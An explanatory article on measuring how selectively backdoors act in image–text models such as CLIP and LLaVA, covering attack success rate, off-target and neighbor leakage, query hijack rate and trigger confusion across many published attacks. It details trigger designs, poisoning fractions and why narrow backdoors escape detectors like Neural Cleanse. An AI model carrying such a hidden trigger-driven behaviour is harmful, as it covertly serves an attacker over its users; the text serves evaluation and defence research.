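# Measuring the selectivity of backdoors in multimodal models: off-target leakage and clean utility

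## Backdoors in models that link images and text

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model. It appears when an input contains a trigger, which may be an image pattern, an object, a word or a string of characters. The attacker wants the model to look normal on every other input. Researchers have measured for years whether backdoors work. Selectivity is a separate property, defined as the degree to which a backdoor acts only on the combination of trigger, source and target that the attacker intended. It is harder to measure in models that take both images and text than in plain image classifiers, because the trigger can be in the image, the text, or partly in each.

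### CLIP and its score

Much of this research concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Its two neural networks are an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each list, called an embedding, can be pictured as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Training on a very large collection of captioned images raises the similarity between each image and its own caption relative to the other captions in the batch, and between each caption and its own image relative to the other images (Liang, Jing et al., *BadCLIP++*, 2026).

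Similarity here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, define the score of an image $x$ and a text $t$ as a scaled version of this cosine:

$$s(x,t)=\gamma\cdot\cos\bigl(f_V(x),\,f_T(t)\bigr)$$

where $f_V$ is the image encoder, $f_T$ the text encoder, and $\gamma$ a scaling factor that the model learns in training. To get the cosine, one multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. Since $\gamma$ is the same for every pair, it never changes which pair comes out on top.

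This one score is enough to build a classifier. The user writes a short text for each class ("a photo of an airplane", "a photo of an automobile", and so on), and the system gives the image the class whose text scores highest:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{y}\, s(x,t_y)$$

Suppose a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the airplane text, 0.21 with the automobile text and 0.18 with the ship text. The model classifies it as "airplane" because that similarity is the highest. This method is called zero-shot classification because it doesn't need labelled pictures of airplanes first. The same comparison also works for image search. To search a collection, the model scores every image against a single text and ranks the images by similarity.

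The classifier compares many texts with one image, while the search engine compares many images with one text. An attacker who changes how the model embeds a single text therefore changes how that text scores against every image, including images that have nothing to do with the attack. Other systems use only half of CLIP, for instance by training a new classifier on the image embeddings alone. Such a classifier takes no text, so a text trigger cannot affect it. Xiang and colleagues record these cases as not applicable rather than as zero, which would look like evidence of safety.

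### Models that answer in free text

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on generative vision-language models, describes their usual design. A vision encoder extracts features from the image, a projection module maps them into the embedding space of a large language model, and the language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Because the answer isn't limited to a fixed list of classes, the attacker's output can take many forms. The benchmark distinguishes five: a fixed refusal, an extra sentence after an otherwise normal answer, compliance with harmful requests, the substitution of one concept for another, and a description of a completely different image chosen by the attacker. Researchers therefore have to define what text counts as a successful attack before they can count successes.

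The rule for counting an attack as successful can greatly change the measured success rate. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows a captioning model that responds to its trigger with the attacker's sentence and then adds a basic description of the image. A rule that requires an exact match would score this as a failure, while a rule that looks for the sentence anywhere in the output would score it as a success. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes a backdoor meant to make a model answer "1337" to any question about an image with the trigger. On a set of scanned receipts, one model did so 78% of the time. The failures clustered on tall, narrow receipts, but all of them were garbled forms of the target rather than the clean answer. Exact matching therefore gives 78%, and counting all hijacked answers gives 100%. Both figures are correct, but the second shows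 how often the trigger had an effect. The choice of rule matters just as much for inputs that should *not* activate the backdoor, where exact matching can miss garbled activations, so the same rule should apply to both.

### Source, target and trigger

The target class is the class or output that the attacker wants the trigger to produce or promote. The source class is the class whose images or text the attacker intends to combine with the trigger. Some backdoors have no source class. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) wanted any image with a small checkerboard patch to land in the class of their choice. Their backdoor raised the similarity between the embeddings of two images with the patch to 0.78, whatever else was in them, compared with about 0.1 typically for two ordinary images.

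Others are narrower by design. BadTextTower, an attack built by Xiang and colleagues, uses automobile as its source class, airplane as its target class and the meaningless string "xbtd" as its trigger. With "xbtd" in front of it, the automobile text should match photographs of airplanes about as well as the airplane text does, and its scores on all other photographs should not change. These class names may seem reversed to readers who know the image-only literature, because the source class here refers to the text that carries the trigger and the target class refers to the photographs that text should match.

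Researchers call a backdoor source-agnostic if the trigger works on inputs from every class, and source-specific if it works only on inputs from the source class. *BadPatches* (2025) distinguishes the two by how the attacker picks the samples to tamper with, while *CASSOCK* (2022) describes how a model with a source-specific backdoor behaves, giving normal predictions on triggered inputs from every other class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls the two types "class-agnostic" and "class-specific", and observes that most attacks and defences up to then concerned class-agnostic backdoors.

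Whether a result counts as leakage depends on whether the attack is source-agnostic or source-specific. If a model classifies a triggered photograph of a frog as "airplane", a source-agnostic attack has worked as intended, but the same result is leakage if the attack was source-specific and meant to change only automobiles.

### Who could plant one

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, lists three ways to insert a backdoor: poisoning the training data, interfering with the training process, and altering the model's parameters directly. Each happens at a different point in the supply chain.

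A data supplier can plant a backdoor by tampering with very few examples. Carlini and Terzis altered 300 of three million training images (0.01%) and reached a success rate of about 50% against zero-shot classifiers. They argue that at least one malicious contributor is likely, since the datasets for such models come from the web without human review. A fine-tuning service, which adapts an existing model to a customer's task, sees both the data and the training run. The threat model in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Chang, Kanhere and colleagues, 2026) includes such services, along with model providers and outsourced data curators. The provider of the weights has the most freedom to alter the model. In the scenario of Xiang and colleagues, the attacker publishes a tampered copy of CLIP and afterwards has no control over the images, the candidate results or the software around the model. Tampering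 with weights also no longer requires much work. The automated agent in *TrojanMaxxing* changed 0.003% of one model's weights and 0.014% of another's, in runs that cost $21 and $10.

Attackers have their own reason to make a backdoor selective. Chang and colleagues point out that if every common sign or near-matching string triggered the hidden behaviour, people would notice and stop trusting the system. Testers are also less likely to find a narrow backdoor by chance, which should worry defenders.

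### Early attacks on contrastive models

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) credits Carlini and Terzis with the first poisoning backdoor on CLIP. BadEncoder, by Jia, Liu and Gong, followed in 2022 and worked directly on the pretrained encoder, moving the embeddings of triggered inputs towards those of the target. In 2024 two groups independently used the name BadCLIP. Liang's group tied a visual trigger to the meaning of the target's text during contrastive training, while Bai's group built an attack that needs both an image trigger and a specially learned prompt. Liang's group has since extended its version into BadCLIP++ and reports a success rate of 99.99% with 0.3% of the data poisoned.

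Xiang and colleagues rebuilt the four earlier attacks and measured how often each produced its target under the conditions its designers had in mind. The success rates ranged from 0.9994 to 1.0000, too close together to distinguish the attacks. They are also a poor guide to other uses of the same file, since all four attacks scored 0.001 or less in their tests of image–text retrieval.

### Attack success rate

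The number in question, attack success rate or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's output. Write $T(x)$ for an input with the trigger added, $f$ for the model, $y$ for the true class and $y^\star$ for the target class. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\#\{(x,y): y\neq y^\star \text{ and } f(T(x))=y^\star\}}{\#\{(x,y): y\neq y^\star\}}$$

This is the definition in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), written as a count. The condition $y\neq y^\star$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so images already in the target class are excluded. The standard CIFAR-10 test set, for example, has 10,000 small images in ten equal classes. If the target is airplane, a perfect model that has no backdoor and ignores the trigger will still label the 1,000 airplanes "airplane". Counting those as successes would give it an ASR of 10%. Something similar seems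 to have happened in the audit by Xiang and colleagues, where clean encoders have a "target success" of 0.0988 on CIFAR-10, about what one would expect if the airplanes were counted.

In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of the test set belongs to the target and the model labels a fraction $a$ of those inputs correctly with the trigger present, the rate over all inputs is

$$R=(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{ASR}+\pi a$$

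The second term matters with ten equal classes but hardly at all with a thousand, and papers differ on whether to exclude target-class inputs. Abad and colleagues define ASR over all triggered inputs. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) excludes target-class inputs from the successes but still divides by the whole test set, so a flawless backdoor on ten equal classes could score no more than 90%. If a test set has 1,000 airplanes and 9,000 other pictures, and a backdoor turns 4,500 of the others into "airplane" while leaving the real airplanes correctly labelled, its ASR is 50% by the formula above, 55% if the airplanes are included, and 45% if they are excluded only from the numerator.

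*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses a stricter version that also excludes inputs the model gets wrong without the trigger. For example, a truck that the model already classified as an airplane doesn't count toward the attack's success. Chang and colleagues exclude no inputs, but this has little effect on their question-answering results because the target answer is "clown", which is rarely the correct answer to a question about a photograph.

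When the trigger is in the text, as in BadTextTower, success is instead measured over images of the target class. The relevant measure is the query hijack rate (QHR), the share of these images for which the triggered source text is the best match. If the source is automobile and the target is airplane, airplane images belong in the count because without a backdoor they should not match an automobile text.

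None of these repairs makes ASR a measure of selectivity. A model that answers "airplane" to everything would have an ASR of 100%, because it would label all 9,000 triggered pictures of other things "airplane". Papers usually report clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without a trigger) next to ASR. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, describes its backdoored language models throughout by these two numbers. The model that always answers "airplane" would have a clean accuracy of only 10%, which reveals the problem. Similar models occur in practice. With a patch trigger in a fifth of the training data, Chang and colleagues obtained an ASR of 0.962 from a model whose clean accuracy had fallen to 0.046.

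A backdoor can score well on both attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy without being selective. A model that predicts "airplane" whenever *any* sticker is in view, but classifies pictures without stickers accurately, has an ASR of 100% and good clean accuracy. In a source-specific attack on automobiles, if all 1,000 triggered automobiles are classified as airplanes, the ASR on the source class is 100% whether the trigger has no effect on the 8,000 triggered pictures of birds, frogs, ships and the rest or causes all of them to be classified as airplanes too. Selectivity depends on the inputs on which the attacker doesn't want the backdoor to act, and ASR excludes them.

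### Where the backdoor should stay silent

The idea of testing those other inputs is nearly as old as the attacks. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reported the attack success rate "with a wrong key", which should be 0% for a good attack. There are four kinds of input to test. In the examples below, the trigger is "xbtd", the source class is automobile and the target class is airplane.

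| Input | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger with unintended classes | The triggered automobile text, scored against photographs of frogs | Off-target leakage |
| A near copy of the trigger | "xbtb" in place of "xbtd" | Neighbor leakage rate (NLR) |
| Part of the trigger | "xbtd" alone, where the full trigger also needs a sticker in the image | Partial-trigger success |
| No trigger | The plain automobile text | False activation |

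Papers use "leakage" for different measurements. Chang and colleagues use "trigger leakage" for activation by near copies of the trigger, which they distinguish from false positives on clean inputs. Xiang and colleagues use "off-target leakage" for the attraction of images outside the target class. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), which studies a text-only model, uses "off-trigger leakage" for activation with no trigger present, which reached 28–29% for backdoors triggered by short medical phrases. A low leakage figure in one paper therefore need not contradict a high one in another, since the two may come from different inputs.

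## Does the trigger attract only the target class?

Leakage to unintended classes first appeared in image classifiers, where a trigger planted on images of one class often worked on images of other classes too. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Demon in the Variant* using GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They pasted a small box onto 200 training images from one class (the source), about 0.5% of the training set, and labelled them as another class (the target). The trained model then assigned 99.6% of triggered source images to the target class. When they pasted the box onto test images from every class, the model assigned 54.6% of them to the target.

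Taking the attack images from more classes raised this figure to 69.6% with two source classes and 95.8% with ten. Using 2,000 images from a single class instead of 200 raised it only to 67.1%. Tang and colleagues also pasted the box onto random images that belonged to none of the 43 classes, and the model assigned 98.7% of these to the target. They attribute this to the model recognising the box separately from the sign and using it as a shortcut to the target class. Every training image with the box was labelled as the target class, so the model could fit those labels without using the sign.

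### Cover images

Tang and colleagues then added cover images, which are training images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. To fit both the cover images and the attack images, the model has to combine the trigger with the content of the picture. With attack images making up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%, the attack success rate on the source class was 97.0%, and the model assigned 12.1% of triggered images from other classes to the target. The earlier figure of 54.6% also includes source-class images, but with 43 classes this makes little difference. Raising the share of cover images to 0.6% reduced leakage to 4.8%, and it stayed near that level up to 1%, the largest share they tried.

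The two usual measures, clean accuracy and success rate, barely reflect this improvement. The model that leaked on 54.6% of triggered images had a success rate of 99.6%, while the one with the most cover images, which leaked on 4.7%, had a success rate of 98.0%. Both had a clean accuracy of 96.5%. Someone who saw only the usual measures would think the two backdoors were nearly equal, and might prefer the first.

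Defenders had more trouble with the selective version. Neural Cleanse, a detection method, searches for a small pattern that sends every image to one class, but a selective trigger works only on images from a chosen source class. When Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 1,376 models with source-specific backdoors, it flagged the real target class in 89 of them and raised 3,096 false alarms on normal classes. The distinction has since become standard in work on detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses "class-conditional" for triggers that work only on a chosen source class and "global" for those that work on any.

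*CASSOCK* reports leakage alongside the success rate for every attack it tests, calling it the "false positive rate". The name can mislead, because the rate is measured on inputs that carry the real trigger but come from classes other than the source. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary source-specific attack with cover images had a success rate of 92.84% and a false positive rate of 13.7%. A variant that varied the trigger's transparency between attack images and cover images reached 95.28% and 1.5%. Clean accuracy was 86.91% for the ordinary attack and 86.35% for the variant, so once again it did not reveal the ninefold difference in leakage.

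Each of those figures is an average over six runs with randomly chosen pairs of source and target. That is better than relying on one pair, since a trigger meant for automobiles may well leak more to trucks than to frogs. But without a breakdown by class, we can't tell how the leakage is distributed. An average of 1.5% over the eight remaining classes of CIFAR-10 could mean 1.5% in each, or 12% in one class and none in the other seven.

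Cover images can also lower the attack's success rate. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested a face-recognition model whose trigger, a pair of sunglasses, was meant to make the model identify one person, and nobody else, as the target. With 50 attack images and 50 cover images, the trigger worked on 75.8% of that person's pictures and on 0.6% of other people's. With only 10 cover images, the figures were 97.2% and 1.7%. Tang and colleagues saw no such drop, with success between 96.3% and 98.0% throughout. This may be because they never used more than one cover image for every two attack images, though the tasks also differ.

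The problem persists in newer kinds of model. *T-Backdoor* (2026) attacks spiking neural networks, which process information as timed pulses. In a test with three source classes, its three types of trigger succeeded on 79% to 84% of samples from those classes, with a "false trigger rate" of 27% to 41%. The paper concludes that the training approach must change before it can produce a strong source-specific attack.

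The choice of test classes also matters. *CASSOCK* takes its cover images from classes that are neither source nor target, which seems natural, since classifying a triggered target-class image as the target class is correct. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes a case where this choice would miss a failure. Its backdoors are in diffusion models, which generate pictures from random noise, and the trigger is a pattern in that noise. The backdoor was supposed to insert a small hidden image into the picture only when the prompt was for the source class. Prompts for unrelated classes stayed clean in every setting, but prompts for the target class also produced the hidden image.

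### BadTextTower and the query hijack rate

Papers on CLIP attacks rarely report leakage. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), for example, compares attacks by success rate, effect on clean accuracy and stealth. BadTextTower, the text-triggered attack by Xiang and colleagues, is an exception, but its test differs from the traffic-sign experiments above, where the trigger was in the image and the classes were fixed. In BadTextTower, the images are all ordinary, and the trigger changes one of the texts with which the model compares them.

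Xiang and colleagues start with the ten class texts of CIFAR-10 and replace the plain automobile text with a triggered version that has "xbtd" at the front. The other nine texts, including the one for airplane, stay the same. If the backdoor works, the model will now match photographs of airplanes to the triggered automobile text.

Write $X_{y^\star}$ for the images of the target class (airplane), $y_s$ for the source class (automobile), and $\hat{y}^{\tau}(x)$ for the class that the model picks for image $x$ when the triggered text is in the list. Then the query hijack rate is

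$$\mathrm{QHR}=\frac{1}{|X_{y^\star}|}\sum_{x\in X_{y^\star}}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}^{\tau}(x)=y_s\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. BadTextTower's QHR is 0.991, so 991 of the 1,000 airplane photographs in the test set had the triggered automobile text as their best match. When Xiang and colleagues put the clean text encoder back, the rate fell to 0.001, or one photograph. The result is also stable, with an average of 0.990 over three training runs.

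This test is demanding because the triggered text has to score higher than the plain airplane text on airplane photographs. If the backdoor had turned the triggered text into an exact copy of the airplane text, the two would tie on every photograph. The formal goal that Xiang and colleagues set for the attack requires only that the two scores be about equal, but the training objective rewards the triggered text for scoring higher. A QHR of 0.991 means that it nearly always does, though QHR doesn't measure the margin. A lead of 0.0001 in cosine similarity counts the same as a lead of 0.05.

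A backdoor that acted on everything would score perfectly on QHR, as it would on attack success rate, so a second count has to cover the images that are not airplanes.

### Nineteen photographs

For those images Xiang and colleagues give a figure of 0.0024, which they call off-target leakage excluding the source class (OTL-ex-source). They provide no formula. The following one is a reconstruction by analogy with QHR, writing $y(x)$ for the true class of image $x$:

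$$\text{OTL-ex-source}=\frac{\#\{x:\ y(x)\notin\{y^\star,y_s\}\ \text{and}\ \hat{y}^{\tau}(x)=y_s\}}{\#\{x:\ y(x)\notin\{y^\star,y_s\}\}}$$

This rate is the share of test images, excluding airplanes and automobiles, whose best match is the triggered automobile text. CIFAR-10 has 8,000 such images, and 19 of them would give 0.0024 after rounding. If Xiang and colleagues dropped automobiles from the count but kept them in the denominator, the same rate would mean 22 out of 9,000, so the choice hardly affects the conclusion. Chance matters more because there are so few cases. A 95% interval around 19 in 8,000 runs from about 0.0014 to 0.0037.

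Automobiles are left out because an automobile photograph that best matches the triggered automobile text may be correctly matched. The text still contains the word "automobile", and the plain automobile text is no longer in the list, so the photograph has no other correct match. Suppose all 1,000 automobile photographs went to the triggered text and no other non-airplane image did. Plain off-target leakage, over the 9,000 images that aren't airplanes, would be 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11. That would suggest the trigger leaks badly, even though every match was correct. Including automobiles would obscure the 19 photographs of interest by adding up to 1,000 harmless ones.

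*CASSOCK* also leaves out the source class, because a triggered source image that is classified as the target class is a success for the attacker. BadTextTower leaves it out because a source image is supposed to match the source text, even when that text carries the trigger.

The leakage figure has no baseline. CIFAR-10 includes a class of trucks, and even a good classifier without a backdoor will sometimes mistake a truck for an automobile, which the formula above counts as leakage. Some or all of the 19 images could be trucks that would have gone to the automobile text without the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues measured QHR with both the clean and the poisoned text encoder, and found that the backdoor raised it from 0.001 to 0.991. They report leakage only for the poisoned encoder. Running the same count on the clean encoder, with "xbtd" still in the text, would show how much of the 0.0024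 the backdoor caused.

### What happens to the automobiles

Leaving out the source class prevents a misleading number, but it also removes any information about the automobiles. Two backdoored models could both have a QHR of 0.991 and an OTL-ex-source of 0.0024 while treating automobiles differently. In one, the triggered text matches both automobiles and airplanes. In the other, it behaves like an airplane text, and photographs of automobiles are matched to some other entry, probably "truck".

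The paper's description of the attack doesn't make clear which of these to expect. The formal goal is to leave scores on non-airplane images unchanged, which would mean that automobile images keep matching the triggered text. But the training objective includes a penalty that pushes down the triggered text's score on all non-airplane images, including automobiles, so training works against those matches.

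A retrieval experiment in the same paper gives an indirect clue. Xiang and colleagues ran 200 queries about cars against a pool of 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. The pool included 250 airplane images. Without the trigger, no query had an airplane among its first five results. With "xbtd" in front, every query did, and for 105 of the 200 an airplane came first. For the other 95, the top result may have been a car, which would mean the triggered text had kept much of its ordinary meaning, or something unrelated, which would mean the trigger had damaged the search in a way that neither QHR nor OTL-ex-source covers. The published measures record only how high the first airplane ranked, so they can't distinguish these cases.

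A direct measurement would only require comparing the share of automobile photographs whose best match is the triggered automobile text before and after the attack. A large drop would worry an attacker, because users might notice the missing cars, and a defender could use it as a warning sign.

### The same trigger on other texts

So far the text has stayed the same and the images have varied. A different kind of leakage can occur when the trigger is put in front of another text. For example, "xbtd" might also change the meaning of the cat text, so that "xbtd" plus cat attracts airplanes. OTL-ex-source doesn't measure this, because its only triggered text is the automobile one.

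The training objective covers both kinds of leakage. One penalty applies when the triggered automobile text scores highly on non-airplane images. Another applies when adding "xbtd" to any other class text moves that text's embedding, though in the main run it has only a tenth of the weight. The evaluation covers less ground:

| Text in the list | Airplane images | Automobile images | Images of the other eight classes |
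|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile text with "xbtd" | 0.991 (QHR) | No figure | 0.0024 (OTL-ex-source) |
| Text of another class with "xbtd", such as cat | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Xiang and colleagues also trained models with bird and cat as the source class, and these had similar success. But they tested each model only on its own source text with the trigger added. No result shows what happens when "xbtd" is added to the cat text in a model whose source class is automobile.

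This gap matters because QHR and OTL-ex-source together are compatible with a backdoor that ignores the source class. If "xbtd" turned *every* text into an airplane text, whatever words came after it, the triggered automobile text would still attract 991 of the 1,000 airplanes and very few other images, as in the published results. The traffic-sign experiment gives a reason to check for this, because a model trained there on a single source class learned to respond to the trigger almost regardless of the picture. BadTextTower's training objective includes a penalty meant to prevent this. The penalty may well work, but Xiang and colleagues have no run without it to show its effect.

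The missing test would use the same procedure as QHR. One would restore the plain automobile text, put "xbtd" in front of the cat text, and measure the share of airplane photographs whose best match is now "cat". A backdoor specific to automobiles should give a rate near zero, as a clean model would. A rate near 0.99 would mean the source class makes no difference. One could repeat this for the other seven classes that are neither source nor target, and for sentences that name no CIFAR-10 class, which are closer to what people type into a search engine.

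A high rate would be a success for a source-agnostic attack such as the one in *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), where any text with the trigger should retrieve images of the target class. The attack pairs its trigger with texts from many categories so that the model will link the target to the trigger alone. BadTextTower, by contrast, is designed to avoid what its paper calls a universal trigger effect.

### From ten classes to a million images

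A leakage of 0.0024 is negligible on CIFAR-10. Leaving aside automobiles, the triggered text attracts 991 airplanes and about 19 other images, so about 98% of what it attracts is on target. That percentage depends heavily on how common the target is. Airplanes make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, but any particular target is likely to be much rarer in a large collection of images from the web.

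If both rates stayed the same in a collection of a million images, 1,000 of them airplanes, the triggered text would attract 991 of the airplanes, as before. It would also attract 0.24% of the other 999,000 images, or about 2,400. Only 29% of the roughly 3,400 attracted images would be airplanes, so most of the backdoor's effect would fall on images the attacker did not intend to affect.

If a fraction $\pi$ of the collection belongs to the target class and $L$ is the leakage rate on everything else, the share of attracted images that are on target is

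$$\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{QHR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{QHR}+(1-\pi)\,L}$$

With BadTextTower's figures, this drops below one half when fewer than about one image in 400 belongs to the target class. The target class was far more common than that in all of the tests by Xiang and colleagues. Airplanes made up 5% of the COCO pool, and the target made up 10% to 20% of the candidates in the tests where the model picked from or reordered a short list. They acknowledge that the size of the effect may change with other pools and queries.

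The example describes a system that acts on every image the text attracts, such as a filter or an automatic labeller. A search engine that shows only the first page of results may do much better, because the user will see only airplanes if all 991 of them score higher than the 2,400 other images. QHR and leakage don't measure that order, because both count best matches one image at a time.

The 0.0024 figure also may not carry over to open retrieval. In the ten-class test, the triggered text competes with nine other texts for each image. A photograph of a frog will usually score higher with the frog text, even if its score with the triggered text has risen somewhat. A search engine ranks all the images against a single query, so a modest rise in the scores of frog images can move them up the list even though the ten-class leakage stays at zero.

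Large collections also contain many things that have no class in CIFAR-10, such as helicopters, gliders, airport terminals and cockpit interiors. These are plausible matches for a text that the model treats as "airplane", and none of the eight remaining classes in the leakage test closely resembles them. The real rate in open retrieval could therefore be considerably higher than 0.0024, or lower if, for example, most of the 19 images were trucks. A fair comparison would run the plain airplane text over the same collection, because an ordinary query for airplanes also retrieves helicopters. Only off-target matches beyond that baseline would be due to imperfect selectivity.

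### Several triggers in one model

If a backdoor has only one trigger and one target, it can only produce the right output when it activates on the right input. A model with several triggers can also fail by responding to one trigger with another trigger's target. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in image-captioning models. In its example, each of four visual patterns makes the model describe a different public figure, whatever the photograph shows.

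Outputs on triggered images fall into three groups. An output is a success if it contains the target that belongs to the trigger, and confusion if it contains one of the other targets. The remaining outputs contain no target. The attack success rate (ASR) and the target confusion rate (TCR) are the shares of outputs in the first two groups, so their sum is the share of triggered images on which some backdoor activated.

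Besides their own attack, they adapted five older ones designed for a single target. The table shows results for four of the six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, using Flickr30K photographs. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | ASR, one target | ASR / TCR, two targets | ASR / TCR, four targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 93.00 | 51.10 / 45.40 | 27.93 / 69.43 |
| ReFool | 97.90 | 67.95 / 29.00 | 48.23 / 50.25 |
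| VL-Trojan | 99.90 | 94.80 / 5.05 | 92.18 / 7.73 |
| MTAttack | 99.90 | 98.45 / 1.55 | 98.13 / 1.85 |

In the row for SIG, the success rate with four targets is only 28%, mostly because the backdoor produced the wrong target rather than because it failed to activate. Adding the confusion rate shows that it activated on 97% of triggered images. It produced the right target in 29% of those cases, hardly better than the 25% expected from picking a target at random. The model had learned to detect that a trigger was present but not which one it was. SIG's 93% success rate with a single target could not reveal this, because the model had no other target to produce by mistake.

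Wang, Pang and colleagues average both rates over all the triggers, which hides differences between individual triggers. A model that picks one of four targets at random will have an ASR of about 25% and a TCR of about 75%, and so will a model that always produces the first target, whichever trigger it sees. The second model is a very different threat, because one of its four backdoors works every time. A table with a row for each trigger and a column for each output would distinguish the two models.

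A low TCR can also be misleading if the backdoor seldom activates. WaNet, another of the adapted attacks, had a TCR of 4.2% on LLaVA-1.5 with two targets and photographs from COCO. Its ASR in that test was only 2.5%, so when a target did appear, it was usually the wrong one. Dividing TCR by the sum of ASR and TCR corrects for this, and gives a confusion rate of 63% for WaNet, against 1.9% for MTAttack on Flickr30K with four targets.

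Tests of defences also need to measure confusion, because a defence can lower an attack's success rate without stopping backdoors from activating. Wang, Pang and colleagues repeated the four-target experiment with JPEG compression applied to the images, a common way to blur out fine trigger patterns. VL-Trojan's success rate fell from 92% to 35%, but its confusion rate rose from 8% to 63%. Some backdoor still activated on 98% of triggered images, almost as many as before, and the model kept describing people who weren't in the picture. Compression made little difference to MTAttack, which had a success rate of 96.43% and a confusion rate of 3.58%.

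TCR assumes a fixed list of targets. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes an "any-to-any" backdoor that lets the attacker change both the trigger and the output after training. The backdoor had high success rates even with trigger images that the model had not seen in training. With this design, whether an output hits the wrong target is a matter of degree. If a trigger meant to produce a husky yields a description of a wolf, the evaluator has to decide whether that is a success, a confusion or something in between.

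## Inputs that resemble the trigger

The tests described so far used the exact trigger and varied the rest of the input. A backdoor may also respond to inputs that only resemble its trigger, such as a misspelled string, a similar emoji or a different vase. Ordinary users could then set it off by accident.

In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested whether parts of a trigger could activate a backdoor in a film-review classifier. The full trigger was a sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. Adding it to reviews produced the attacker's label 96.0% of the time. The fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends", which any reviewer might write, did so 94.4% of the time. A fragment that mentioned the cinema but not the friends or the weekend did so 39.6% of the time. In a model without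 a backdoor, the same additions produced that label only 6% to 7% of the time, so the backdoor caused most of the effect.

Yang and colleagues call this the false triggered rate, and score a trigger by averaging the rate over several plausible fragments. They added the fragments to all test reviews outside the target class because too few reviews contained them. The rate therefore measures how the model responds to a fragment, not how often people write it.

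### Neighbor leakage rate

Chang and colleagues introduced a similar measure for vision-language models, the neighbor leakage rate (NLR). It is the share of inputs with a near copy of the trigger that still activate the backdoor. Write $N(t)$ for the near copies of trigger $t$ that the evaluator has chosen, and $T_n(x)$ for input $x$ with near copy $n$ added. With $f$ for the model and $y^\star$ for the attacker's output,

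$$\mathrm{NLR}(t)=\frac{\#\{(x,n):\ n\in N(t)\ \text{and}\ f(T_n(x))=y^\star\}}{\#\{(x,n):\ n\in N(t)\}}$$

where both counts run over the pairs in the test. If an evaluator adds three near copies to each of 100 photographs, and 240 of the 300 results show the attacker's output, the NLR is 0.80.

Chang and colleagues separately report the false positive rate, which is how often clean inputs activate the backdoor. Ordinary test photographs rarely contain anything like the trigger, so a model can have a false positive rate near zero and an NLR near one.

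NLR averages the rates at which near copies activate the backdoor without regard to how common each copy is, so it doesn't predict how often accidental activations will happen in use. If a share $p_n$ of ordinary inputs contains near copy $n$, and that copy activates the backdoor at rate $r_n$, near copies will accidentally activate it on about $\sum_n p_n r_n$ of those inputs. For example, one trigger in the study is "monet", which is one letter away from both "money" and "mopet". Photographs of shops and advertisements will contain "money" far more often than "mopet", but a test that included both would weight them equally.

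One can choose near copies of a string systematically by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. For example, "xbtb" is at distance 1 from "xbtd". Even a short trigger like the ten-letter "riddikulus", also used in the study, has more than 500 lowercase neighbours at distance 1, so a test will usually cover only a sample of them.

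Another method replaces characters with look-alikes (homoglyphs), such as a zero for the letter O or a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Edit distance counts these as ordinary substitutions, although a reader may not see them. In many typefaces the Cyrillic and Latin letters look identical, so no model could tell them apart once the string is part of an image, and a high NLR on such pairs is unavoidable. Reporting these pairs separately from copies that a careful reader could distinguish would be more informative.

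### Icons, patches and text

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, on 2,000 questions about photographs. In some of the examples they added a trigger to the photograph and changed the answer to "clown". They compared an emoji-like icon, an optimised patch that resembles noise, and a short string drawn in the image. Each trigger had two near copies. These are the results with 3% of the training data poisoned, or about 60 examples:

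| Trigger | Attack success rate | NLR, two near copies | False positive rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icon | 0.994 | 0.992 and 0.996 | 0.014 | 0.724 |
| Text | 0.986 | 0.904 and 0.944 | 0.014 | 0.724 |
| Patch | 0.798 | 0.824 and 0.788 | 0.642 | 0.272 |

The icon backdoor responds to two other icons as reliably as to its own, even though it does very well on the usual measures. It works almost every time and hardly ever activates on clean photographs, and the model still answers 72% of ordinary questions correctly. The text backdoor is only slightly more precise, and its NLR rises to 0.974 and 0.988 when 5% of the data is poisoned.

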